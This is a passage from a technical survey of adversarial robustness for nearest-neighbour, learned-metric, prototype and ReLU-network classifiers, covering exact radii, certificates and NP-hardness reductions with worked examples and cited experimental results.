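An altered input y is at least as close to a B point x_i as to the origin when y · x_i ≥ α²/2, which means that y must go at least half as far as x_i does in the direction of x_i. If the B points are close together, they lie in similar directions from the origin, so a single move makes progress towards all of them. The attacker needs a longer move to meet all the conditions when the points are more spread out, because their directions differ more.

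For a clique of size q, the best altered input is the sum of the q points divided by q + 1, and its distance from the origin is

α √( q / (2(q + 1)) )

If even one pair among the q vertices is unconnected, the distance is at least

α √( q / (2(q + 1 − δ)) ), where δ = (β² − α²) / (qα²)

This is slightly larger because δ is positive. Deciding whether any change up to the smaller distance alters the prediction is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the graph has a clique of size q.

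Two graphs with six vertices and three edges at each vertex show the effect. The first is made of the corners and edges of a triangular prism and contains triangles, which are cliques of size 3. The second connects each of three houses to each of three wells. It contains no triangle because no two houses are connected, and neither are any two wells. With q = 3 and k = 5, α² is 12 and β² is 16. The radius is 2.121 for the prism and 2.191 for the houses and wells, so deciding whether a change of 2.15 is enough also decides whether the graph has a triangle.

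The repeated points at the origin are only a convenience. The full proof keeps one and replaces the others with distinct points extremely close to the origin, each still at distance α from every B point.

Each quadratic programme in this construction is still easy to solve. The hard part is choosing which q points to approach together, because looking at the points one at a time does not show which groups form a clique. The construction also needs many dimensions, at least n² for n vertices. In the plane, however, n training points have fewer than n²/2 pairwise bisectors, and these lines create at most about n⁴/8 regions. The order of the neighbours is constant within each region, so an algorithm can check every region in polynomial time for any k.

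### Quick bounds, and why they move apart

Wang and colleagues extend their single-bisector certificate to k-NN without solving any programmes. As before, let C_ij be the distance from the input to the bisector of a same-class point x_i and an other-class point x_j, or zero if the input is already on x_j's side. For k = 3, the attacker can ignore one same-class point, so bringing x_j into a winning position requires a change of at least the second-largest C_ij. Two other-class points have to reach such a position, so the certificate is the second smallest of these values over all x_j. For general k, with h = (k + 1)/2, the formula is

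certificate = h-th smallest over other-class x_j of [ h-th largest over same-class x_i of C_ij ]

In the worked example, the values are 0.671 and 0.208 for R and 1.5 and 1.054 for S. The second-largest value is 0.208 for R and 1.054 for S, so the certificate is 1.054, which is the exact radius. The calculation takes about the same time for every k. It also gives a valid certificate when there are more than two labels, because an input cannot lose its label unless at least (k + 1)/2 voters have other labels.

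Wang and colleagues use a greedy attack to compute an upper bound. The attack selects one group of (k + 1)/2 other-class points and solves a programme that makes all of them closer than every same-class point. It then drops (k − 1)/2 same-class points that have positive weights in the dual solution and solves the programme again. It drops only points with positive weights because removing any other constraint would leave the answer unchanged.

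They tested both bounds on 100 correctly classified MNIST images, using only the digits 0 and 8. The table gives the average l2 size for each bound and for an attack that moves the image in a straight line towards a group of nearby points from the other class.

| k | Certificate | Greedy attack | Straight-line attack | Greedy attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 1.10 |
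| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 1.73 |

As k increases, the certificate falls slightly, while the changes the attack needs grow by about half. The average radius at k = 9 could be anywhere between 2.183 and 3.786, which includes the entire range for k = 1. These bounds therefore cannot show whether adding voters made this classifier more or less robust.

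Part of the gap arises because the certificate treats the other-class points separately. For each one, it can leave out a different set of same-class points and use a different altered input, whereas a real attack needs one altered input that works for the whole group. For example, suppose that k = 3, the input is at 0 on a line, the same-class points are at −1 and 1, and the other-class points are at −2 and 2. The input becomes closer to −2 than to 1 when it moves more than 0.5 to the left, and closer to 2 than to −1 when it moves more than 0.5 to the right, so the certificate is 0.5. But no single move does both. The training point furthest from the input is always one of the two other-class points, so both same-class points are always among the three nearest, the prediction never changes, and the true radius is infinite.

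The greedy attack also gets further from the optimum as the number of choices grows. At k = 9 it needs a group of five other-class points. MNIST has roughly 5,900 training images of each of these two digits, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible groups. The attack stops at the first group for which it finds a solution. It also chooses which same-class points to ignore based on the solution to a programme that ignores none of them. These choices may be good, but without an exact answer there is no way to know how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate.

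### Searching outwards from the input

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) introduces GeoAdEx, an algorithm that searches the order-k cells, nearest to the input first. It starts in the cell that contains the input, measures the distance from the input to each of the cell's facets (the flat sides where it meets other cells), and puts the facets in a queue. It then repeatedly takes out the nearest facet. If the cell beyond that facet has the same label, GeoAdEx adds the new cell's facets to the queue and continues. If the label is different, the search ends, and the distance to the facet is the radius.

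This works because the algorithm removes facets from the queue in order of increasing distance, so it has processed every closer facet by the time it reaches a cell with a different label. If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last facet it removed is still a valid certificate. Jordan and colleagues proved the same property for a search through the pieces of a ReLU network, and their proof applies here because order-k cells also fit together along their faces.

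Crossing a facet replaces one of the k voters with another training point. There are k(n − k) possible replacements, but GeoAdEx can rule some out because the ordinary Voronoi cell of the incoming point must touch the ordinary cell of at least one current voter. Finding which ordinary cells touch is also slow in high dimensions, so for k above 1 GeoAdEx considers only a limited number of candidates, 20 in its main experiments. This makes the search faster but removes the guarantee of an exact answer, since the algorithm may overlook the facet that leads to the nearest adversarial example.

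The experiments used seven datasets with 490 to 15,000 training points and 2 to 54 features, far fewer than MNIST's 784. For k = 1, the exact version of GeoAdEx took from 15 seconds to more than five hours in total, while Wang and colleagues' exact method took from 2 seconds to less than six minutes. For k = 3, with a limit of 100 seconds per input, GeoAdEx took 12 to 107 minutes. Wang and colleagues' greedy attack took two to six minutes, but it gives no certificate.

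Using fewer candidates can make the search slower. In a test on a diabetes dataset, 41 of 100 searches reached their time limit with five candidates, but only 14 did with 20. With too few candidates, the algorithm misses nearby cells with a different label and has to search further out. With 80 or more, each cell takes longer to process, and 15 to 17 searches reached the limit.

More time doesn't help every attack. For k above 1, Yang and colleagues' approximate attack searches only the cells that contain a training point from another class. There are at most n of these, so it soon finishes, even though many other cells could contain a smaller change.

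### Certifying a whole region at once

A certifier can also fix the size of the change in advance instead of finding the radius. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε (an l-infinity limit), the altered inputs fill a box around x, and the certifier has to decide whether every point in the box gets the same label.

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, does this by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values. For each training point, the certifier computes the smallest and largest possible distance from a point in the box. If one training point's range ends before another's begins, the first training point is closer everywhere in the box. The certifier uses these comparisons to work out the minimum and maximum number of votes each label can receive. If one label's minimum is higher than every other label's maximum, the prediction cannot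 change.

Such a certifier is an incomplete verifier, meaning that its certificates are always valid but it may fail to certify an input that is robust. Suppose the input is at 10 on a line and can move by up to 2, with a training point labelled A at 15 and another labelled B at 18. The distance to the A point is between 3 and 7, and the distance to the B point is between 6 and 10. These ranges overlap, so a 1-NN certifier that uses only the ranges cannot rule out B, even though the A point is always 3 closer. The ranges overlap because they are computed separately, and the distance to the A point is 7 only when the input is at 8, while the distance to the B point is 6 only when the input is at 12.

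More detailed representations can keep track of the fact that both distances depend on the same altered input. With Euclidean distance, a certifier can also compare the squared distances directly, since their difference is linear in the altered input. A training point x_i is closer than x_j throughout the box exactly when

d_j² − d_i² > 2ε × (the l1 length of x_j − x_i)

where d_i and d_j are the distances from the original input. In the example, the left-hand side is 64 − 25 = 39 and the right-hand side is 12, so the A point is always closer.

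The cruder calculations can be enough when the permitted change is small. In tests with changes of up to 2% and k between 1 and 7, a certifier based on abstract interpretation proved more than 90% of test inputs robust on several standard datasets, so a perfect certifier could add fewer than ten percentage points on those datasets.

### An exact certifier, and the hardness result

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a complete verifier, one that always gives the right answer if it has enough time. The verifier determines whether k-NN assigns the same label throughout a region of permitted changes around the input. It divides space into hypercubes (boxes with sides of equal length) and combines this division with a graph called an adversarial proximity precedence graph.

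The nodes of this graph are training points, and its edges record which points are closer to the region of permitted changes. Each path through k nodes that is consistent with these relations represents a possible set of neighbours, and the certifier collects the winning label from each path. If all the labels are the same, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Unlike separate vote counts for each label, the graph tracks which training points can vote together.

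Comparing training points in pairs over the whole region does not always give an exact answer, but dividing the region can help. In the earlier example of four points on a line, the same-class points are at −1 and 1, the other-class points are at −2 and 2, and the input is at 0. If the input can move by up to 1.6, each same-class point is further away than each other-class point somewhere in the region, so pairwise comparisons cannot rule out a vote by both other-class points. Suppose the region is divided at 0. In the left half, the point at 2 is always further away than both same-class points and never closer than the point at −2. It can at most tie for third place, so both same-class points are always among the three voters. The right half is a mirror image, so the prediction is safe in the whole region.

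Ranzato and colleagues report that their method certifies significantly more inputs than earlier techniques and still scales to widely used datasets. The additional inputs were already robust, but incomplete certifiers could not prove it.

An exact certifier is consistent with the hardness result, because it can always be correct and still take exponential time on some inputs. Dividing a region can itself take a lot of computation, since halving the range of every coordinate once in 784 dimensions would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. For small k, the programmes described above already give an exact polynomial-time method, and a box only adds linear constraints to them. The practical problem is to avoid most of the n^k combinations.

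A small region often makes this possible, because most training points are too far away to vote. A certifier can exclude any training point that has at least k others closer to every part of the region. If this leaves 12 candidates out of 1,000 for k = 5, there are at most 792 sets of voters to consider instead of 8 trillion. As the region grows, more training points become candidates and this advantage shrinks.

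The clique construction is designed to remove the advantage. All the points that represent vertices are equally far from the input, so the bisector of any two passes through the input. Even in a tiny region around the input, neither point is always closer, and a certifier cannot use their distances to favour one group of vertices over another. Real images rarely have such exact ties, but Wang and colleagues' widening bounds show that the range of possible radii can still be large on ordinary data when an algorithm examines only a few combinations.

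## One nearest neighbour with a different distance

Even with a single neighbour, the exact method works only if the boundary between any two training points is flat, as it is with Euclidean distance. Many nearest-neighbour classifiers use another distance, such as l1 (Manhattan distance), a count of differing yes-or-no features, or a distance learned from the data. The radius is still easy to compute for some of these, but with l1 it can be NP-hard to compute even when there are only two training points.

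### The l1 bisector has bends

Suppose a 1-NN rule uses l1 distance and has training points at (0, 0) and (4, 2). An input (z₁, z₂) is equally far from both when

|z₁| + |z₂| = |z₁ − 4| + |z₂ − 2|

This bisector follows the vertical line z₁ = 3 below z₂ = 0, the sloping line z₁ + z₂ = 3 between (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the vertical line z₁ = 1 above z₂ = 2. The points (3, −1) and (2, 1) both lie on it, but their midpoint (2.5, 0) is closer to the first training point. The second training point's region is therefore not convex.

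The bends come from the absolute values. When a coordinate is outside the interval between the two training points' values, moving it further out changes both distances equally. Inside the interval, moving it one unit puts the input one unit closer to one training point and one unit further from the other. Each coordinate can be below, inside or above its interval, so d coordinates divide the space into up to 3^d boxes, and the difference between the two distances is linear within each box. Solving one linear programme per box would give the exact radius, but for 784-pixel images there could be about 10³⁷⁴ boxes.

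### A knapsack problem made from two training points

Barceló and colleagues prove NP-completeness with one training point in each class by translating a version of the knapsack problem. In this version, each item has a weight and a value, both positive whole numbers. The question is whether a knapsack that carries at most weight W can hold items worth at least half the value of all the items.

The translation puts the input at the origin and uses one coordinate for each item. For item i, with weight w_i and value v_i, the other-class point g has coordinate w_i, and the same-class point h has the slightly smaller coordinate w_i − γv_i, where γ is 1 divided by twice the largest item value. The attacker may change the input by up to W in l1 distance.

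Moving a coordinate from 0 to h_i uses up most of w_i but doesn't help the attacker, because the input gets closer to both points equally. Only the short stretch from h_i to g_i helps, because crossing it reduces g's extra distance by 2γv_i. At the origin, g is further away than h by γ times the total value, so the attacker has to cross this stretch in coordinates whose values add up to half the total.

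For example, three items with weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5 give γ = 0.1, g = (2, 3, 4) and h = (1.7, 2.6, 3.5). The origin is at distance 9 from g and 7.8 from h, so it has h's label, and the attacker has to close a gap of 1.2.

| Coordinate | Cost of moving it to g's value | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.8 |
| Third | 4 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 5, the attacker can move the first two coordinates to reach (2, 3, 0). This point is 4 from g and 4.2 from h, so the label changes. With a budget of 4, the attacker can cross only one stretch, which narrows the gap by at most 1.0, so the label cannot change.

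The attacker can also stop partway through a stretch. The exact radius is 4.9, at (1.9, 3, 0), which is 4.1 from both points. Barceló and colleagues show that allowing partial moves doesn't make the problem easier than knapsack, where an item is either packed or left out. If two coordinates are partway through their stretches, the attacker can move one forward and the other back by the same amount without changing the total distance moved or the gap. Repeating this leaves at most one unfinished stretch. Finishing it adds less than 1 to the distance, and because the budget and the weights are whole numbers, the total stays within the budget. In the example, rounding 4.9 up gives 5, the lightest load worth half the total value.

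Voráček and Hein had already used knapsack in 2022 to prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two prototypes, whether the change is measured in l1 or l2. Barceló and colleagues extend the l1 result to k-NN for every odd k, with (k + 1)/2 training points in each class.

The knapsack proof relies on numbers with many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves knapsack quickly by tabulating the best value achievable at each total weight. The case of two training points and 256 brightness levels per pixel would therefore not be very hard. With many training points, however, the moved input must be closer to some point of another class than to every point of its own class, and the table would have to record a separate difference in distance for each own-class point.

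### The perturbation norm matters too

In the knapsack example, l1 is both the classifier's distance and the perturbation norm. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance instead, l1 changes are easy to analyse. The squared Euclidean distances from the origin to g and h are 29 and 21.9, and the largest difference between their coordinates is 0.5. The formula for a single bisector gives a radius of

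(29 − 21.9) / (2 × 0.5) = 7.1

The attacker changes only the third coordinate, where g and h differ most, and reaches (0, 0, 7.1). Under Euclidean distance, each unit of movement along a given coordinate makes the same progress wherever it starts, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which stretches to combine. With more training points, the problem becomes a set of linear programmes, as before.

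The classifier can also keep l1 distance if the perturbation is measured in the l-infinity norm. Each coordinate can then move by up to the full radius, however far the others move. For a given other-class point, the best perturbation moves every coordinate towards that point's value, stopping if it gets there. This perturbation is the best against every same-class point at once, so it is the only one that needs checking for that other-class point. In the example, the l-infinity radius is 2.9, reached at (2, 2.9, 2.9), which is 1.2 from both g and h.

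A related problem, in which an attacker can change certain features by any amount but cannot change the rest, is easy for the same reason. Barceló and colleagues show that for 1-NN with l1 distance, it can be solved by copying the changeable features from each point of the other class in turn and checking the label. In the example, an attacker who can change only the third feature can do no better than (0, 0, 4), which is still closer to h, so the attack cannot succeed.

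If the classifier itself uses l-infinity distance, the problem is NP-hard for all three perturbation norms. Voráček and Hein prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. In l-infinity distance, an input is far from a training point if any one coordinate differs enough. To change the label, the input must be at least as far from every same-class point as from some other-class point. Their construction has one same-class point for each clause and a single other-class point, and it limits the input's coordinates to values between 0 and 1. The other-class point is at least 2 away from every permitted input. A clause's point is never more than 2 away, and it is exactly 2 away only if the input satisfies the clause. The label can therefore change only if the input satisfies every clause,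 so even deciding whether any permitted input can get the other label is NP-complete.

Voráček and Hein's results for the exact radius are as follows.

| Classifier's distance | l1 changes | l2 changes | l-infinity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| l2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Barceló and colleagues leave open whether l2 is the only distance in this family that makes the problem tractable when the same norm also measures the change to the input.

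Attacks and certificates can give close bounds even where the table lists a problem as NP-hard. For l-infinity distance, the difficulty comes from having many same-class points, and the distance to a single bisector is quick to compute. Voráček and Hein used the single-bisector certificate on an l-infinity prototype classifier for MNIST and attacked the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They found that between 78.68% and 78.86% of test images were both correctly classified and robust to l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The certificate is much less useful for l1 distance with l1 or l2 changes, because even the distance to a single bisector is NP-hard to compute.

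### Flipping yes-or-no features

When every feature is 0 or 1, classifiers often use Hamming distance, the number of features in which two inputs differ. The attacker then flips whole features. With one training point in each class, the smallest attack is easy to find. If the two training points differ in a feature, flipping that feature of the input to match the other-class point reduces the gap between the input's distances to the two points by 2. All such flips have the same effect, so the attacker only has to count how many it needs.

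Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete when there are many training points. They start from the vertex cover problem, which is to find a small set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph.

For 1-NN, the construction has one feature for each vertex and two extra features. The input is 1 in every feature. Each edge becomes a point in the same class as the input, with a 1 at the edge's two ends and in the first extra feature, and 0 elsewhere. The only point in the other class has a 1 in the second extra feature and 0 elsewhere. At the start, this point is 2 further from the input than each edge's point.

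Flipping the first extra feature closes the gap for every edge, but the resulting ties go to the input's original label. Flipping a vertex's feature then breaks the tie for every edge that ends at that vertex and doesn't change the gap for the others. The smallest successful attack therefore takes one more flip than the number of vertices in the smallest vertex cover. A triangle and a star with three arms both have three edges, but covering the triangle takes two vertices and covering the star takes only the centre, so the radius is 3 flips for the triangle and 2 for the star.

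Solvers designed for hard combinatorial problems can still find exact answers on moderately large datasets. Barceló and colleagues tried integer quadratic programming, which optimises a quadratic function with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

Their SAT version has one variable for each feature of the altered input and one for each other-class point, with the latter set to true if that point is chosen as the nearest neighbour. For every same-class point, a condition requires the altered input to match the chosen point on more than half of the features where those two training points differ. The search is repeated with different limits on the number of flipped features. Any solution is an attack, while a proof that none exists certifies that the input is robust up to that limit.

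For a 1-NN classifier trained on black-and-white MNIST images of 4s and 9s, the smallest change that made it classify one 4 as a 9 altered 13 of the 784 pixels. Barceló and colleagues say that exact answers take less than two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of training points, although in their results section they claim this only for up to a thousand points. They timed an integer programming solver and a SAT solver on a laptop, using random features and labels. Integer programming scaled better, but it ran on eight threads while the SAT solver used one.

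Scaling up to a full image dataset would be much harder. The SAT version needs a condition for every pair of training points with different labels, which is 250,000 conditions for 1,000 points split equally between two classes. Distinguishing one MNIST digit from the other nine would take about 324 million.

### A learned linear distance

Many learned distances keep the bisector flat. A Mahalanobis distance uses a matrix M to decide how much differences in each feature, and combinations of features, should count:

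d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

The matrix M must be positive semi-definite so that no distance is negative. Using this distance is the same as applying a fixed linear transformation to the data and then taking the squared Euclidean distance. The quadratic term, now x′ᵀMx′, cancels as before, so comparing two distances still gives a linear inequality. The exact method therefore needs only one convex quadratic programme per other-class point, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. The attacker's change is still measured on the original features.

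In the earlier example, with the input at the origin, P = (0, 1), Q = (1, −1.5) and R = (2, 0), the Euclidean radius was 0.683. If squared differences in the first coordinate count four times as much, the radius rises to 1.141. If those in the second coordinate count three times as much instead, it falls to 0.139. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant has no effect, so these differences come from the relative weights of the features.

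A metric trained only for accuracy may therefore reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods could produce metrics less robust than plain Euclidean distance. They instead trained M to increase the single-bisector certificate, which for a pair of training points is

(d_M(x, x_j) − d_M(x, x_i)) / (2‖M(x_j − x_i)‖)

or zero if this is negative. The formula shows directly how changing M changes the certificate, whereas the exact method returns only a number. They used the certificate for training and the exact method for testing 1-NN. On six datasets, their metric reduced robust error without increasing ordinary error compared with earlier metric-learning methods.

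### Learned prototypes

The radius can also be computed for learned prototypes under Euclidean distance, because the quadratic programmes need only a list of labelled points, which do not have to be real examples.

For other distances, a certificate may be easy to compute even when the exact radius is not. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, prove that the triangle-inequality certificate, half the gap between the two nearest distances, is valid for any seminorm. A seminorm is like a norm except that it can assign size zero to some non-zero changes. The result requires the same seminorm for the classifier's distance and the size of the attacker's change.

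Saralajew and colleagues call the certificate tight because it equals the radius for some inputs, but it can be far smaller for others. In the knapsack example, the certificate is (9 − 7.8)/2 = 0.6, about an eighth of the true radius of 4.9.

Learned prototypes can also make a classifier more robust. Voráček and Hein trained their 4,000 MNIST prototypes to increase the single-bisector certificate. Their classifier was 97.3% accurate, slightly more than the 1-NN rule they tested. It classified 75.5% of test images correctly under every l2 change of up to 1.5, compared with 52.1% for 1-NN. For changes of up to 2.0, the figures were 56.1% and 23.7%. All four robustness figures are exact, so neither a weaker attack nor a better certificate can explain the improvement.

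### Distances that vary from place to place

The cancellation that makes the bisector flat requires the same M for both training points. Suppose we multiply squared distances by four for the training point at (0, 0) and leave them unchanged for the one at (3, 0). The two weighted distances are then equal on a circle of radius 2 centred on (−1, 0). The region belonging to (3, 0) is everything outside this circle, so it is not convex. Giving each class or prototype its own metric can therefore remove the convex pieces on which the exact method depends.

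A metric can also depend on the input. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, blends feature weights attached to a few reference points, giving more influence to those near the input, and chooses the weights with a genetic algorithm. All training points share the same matrix M(x′) at any one input, so the term x′ᵀM(x′)x′ still cancels. But the remaining terms also contain M(x′), which changes as the attacker moves x′, so the comparison is no longer linear. Distances measured on a neural network's features cause a similar problem, which a later section covers.

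Touza proves a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a quantity can change. If moving the input by r changes its distance from any training point by at most κr, no change smaller than

(D − d) / (2κ)

can alter a 1-NN prediction, where d and D are the learned distances to the nearest same-class and other-class points. This is the triangle-inequality certificate with an extra factor of κ to allow for the changing metric.

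With the settings in Touza's experiments, the formula for κ gives more than 1,200 on any dataset, so a gap of 1 between the two distances certifies robustness to changes of at most about 0.0004. The true radius may be much larger.

The flexible metric brought only limited gains in accuracy. On an artificial problem where the relevant feature differed between two regions, it scored 93.2%, compared with 91.4% for the best fixed metric. Touza found no significant overall difference between the methods across thirteen public datasets. A single set of feature weights for the whole space worked better when there were irrelevant features or random noise in the test inputs. Those weights define a fixed Mahalanobis distance, so the exact method applies to the resulting 1-NN rule.

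## A ReLU network: why the exact radius is NP-hard

A ReLU network's decision boundaries are made of flat pieces, unlike those of a rule whose metric changes from place to place. The exact radius is still hard to compute, because there can be exponentially many convex pieces and the network's weights define them only indirectly.

### One linear function for each activation pattern

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, called a bias. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it and is called active. Otherwise, the unit outputs zero. An activation pattern specifies which hidden units are active.

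For a given pattern, each unit in the first layer outputs either a linear function of the input or zero, so each unit in the second layer receives a linear function of the input, and the same holds for every later layer. Each unit is therefore active when a linear inequality in the input holds, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron with at most one inequality per hidden unit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call this polyhedron an activation region.

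Within one region, the nearest input with a different label is easy to find. For each other label, we add the inequality that its score is at least the current label's, and solve one convex programme.

Suppose a network has two inputs, z₁ and z₂, and two hidden units, ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). It labels an input B when the two units' outputs add up to at least 1, and A otherwise. For the input (−0.2, −0.2), the four patterns give the following results.

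| Active units | Sum | Nearest input labelled B | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | None | – |
| First only | z₁ | (1, −0.2) | 1.2 |
| Second only | z₂ | (−0.2, 1) | 1.2 |
| Both | z₁ + z₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.990 |

The radius is 0.990. Both units are inactive at the input, so the sum is constant nearby and an attacker can't use its slope to choose which way to move.

With N hidden units, this procedure may have to check 2^N patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if N has a fixed upper limit.

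### How many patterns occur

Many patterns describe empty regions because their inequalities contradict one another. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane. If m hyperplanes have no accidental alignments, they cut d-dimensional space into exactly

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m units. A layer of 40 units has 821 regions when there are two inputs, about 1.2 billion when there are ten, and all 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, when there are 40 or more.

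In a deeper network, the surface where a unit switches can bend each time it meets the switching surface of a unit in an earlier layer, so the same number of units can create more regions. With h hidden layers of n units each, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^(hd).

Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary networks have far fewer. They prove that, under mild conditions on random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

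(TN)^d / d!

when N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steep the network is and how its biases are distributed. Unlike the general limit, this one does not grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions while training networks on MNIST, using planes through the origin and two training images. For three hidden layers of 20 units, they would expect about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions in such a plane, while the general limit is of the order of 20⁶, or 64 million. The counts began close to the expected values and changed little during training. They stayed at a similar level even when the networks had to memorise random data.

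This does not give an efficient algorithm, because the number of inputs is still in the exponent. The planes have two dimensions, but an MNIST image has 784. When a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is 2^N for N hidden units, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 units. The limit is also on the average number of regions, so a particular network can have many more.

### A network that computes the size of a cut

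We can prove NP-hardness by translating a known hard problem into a question about a network, since a large number of regions is not a proof by itself. A simple example uses the problem of finding the largest cut in a graph, which is NP-hard. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one hidden layer that computes the size of a cut. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex and two hidden units for each edge:

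g(x) = sum over all edges {i, j} of [ ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i) ]

The two units for an edge add up to |x_i − x_j|. If every input is 0 or 1, an edge contributes 1 when its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the output is the size of the cut.

The maximum of g over the unit box is the size of the largest cut, even though the box includes inputs between 0 and 1. If we fix all the inputs except one, g is a convex function of the remaining input, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. We can therefore move the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time without lowering the output, which is then the size of a cut.

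A small change turns this into a question about the radius. Let the classifier return B when g is greater than 1 and A otherwise. Put the input at the centre of the box, where every coordinate is ½ and g is 0, and measure changes in l-infinity. Differences between coordinates grow in proportion to the size of the change, so the largest output within distance r is 2r times the size of the largest cut. This gives

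radius = 1 / (2 × size of the largest cut)

for any graph with at least one edge. A polynomial-time algorithm for the radius would therefore find the size of the largest cut in polynomial time.

The smallest interesting case is a triangle, which has three edges and so needs six hidden units. Of the 64 conceivable patterns, only six describe regions with any volume, one for each order of the three inputs, because the order determines the sign of every difference. In all six regions, the output is twice the gap between the largest and smallest inputs. The maximum is 2, reached at (1, 0, 0) for example, because splitting three vertices into two groups always leaves at least two together. The radius at the centre is ¼, and (0.75, 0.25, 0.5) lies on the boundary.

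At the centre, every hidden unit receives exactly zero. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so an attack that follows the slope doesn't move. A small random step solves this problem for the triangle. From almost any nearby point, raising the largest input and lowering the smallest leads to the maximum.

On larger graphs, a local search can get stuck even after it leaves the centre. Suppose two hubs are connected to each other and each has two leaves, which makes six vertices and five edges. The largest cut contains all five edges and puts the hubs in different groups. If a local search starts with the hubs at 0.6 and 0.59 and all four leaves at 0.5, following the slope moves both hubs up to 1 and all the leaves down to 0. That split cuts only four edges, but every small move from there lowers the output. An attack based on this search would need a change of ⅛, while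 the true radius is 1/10.

### Small regions and approximate answers

Allowing only smaller changes to the input does not necessarily make the problem easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the same network but give each edge a positive or negative whole-number weight. They prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and the problem is just as hard within a tiny ball around the origin as in the whole space. As in the clique construction for k-NN, the boundaries between the pieces all pass through the input.

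The same network shows that the radius can't be usefully approximated in the worst case. Suppose a classifier returns B when the network's output is positive and A otherwise. At the origin, where the output is 0, the radius is zero if some cut has a positive total weight and infinite if none does. An algorithm that approximates the radius to within any finite factor would have to distinguish these two cases.

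### From Reluplex to attacks and training

The first NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks had gaps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translated 3-SAT into a network by representing true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none is. The formula is satisfied when the clause values add up to the number of clauses.

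Because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues tried to keep them close to 0 or 1. They added units that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. But an input of ½ gives 0, which meets the requirement. If every input is ½, so is every literal, and the literals in each clause add up to 1.5. Every clause then counts as satisfied, even if the formula has no solution.

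Sälzer and Lange repaired this part of the proof and the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the altered input as evidence for a "yes" answer without showing that it could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per hidden unit and can be checked by solving a linear programme. They also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

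According to Froese and colleagues, Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that even an approximate radius is hard to compute in polynomial time for networks with a single output and any number of layers.

These proofs concern general questions about a network's inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, show that the special case of adversarial attacks is no easier. Deciding whether a successful attack of a given size exists is NP-complete for l1, l2, l-infinity and the other lp norms. Proving that no such attack exists is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a Boolean formula has no solution.

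Networks therefore differ from 1-NN in whether robustness always has a short proof, as well as in running time. For a 1-NN rule with Euclidean distance, a set of dual weights for each point of another class is a short, checkable proof of robustness. For ReLU networks, robust inputs cannot all have short proofs unless every unsatisfiable formula also has a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most theorists doubt.

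Marro and Lombardi also study training, where the problem is to decide whether any weights keep the prediction the same under every permitted change. Even for a single input, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. An attacker has to find one change that works, while a defender has to find weights that withstand every change. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences.

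The theorem only partly supports that explanation, because it describes the worst case and allows restrictions on which weights are valid. Without such restrictions, the defender of an ordinary network could set all the weights to zero, which would make the classifier perfectly robust but useless.

### Random noise on the weights

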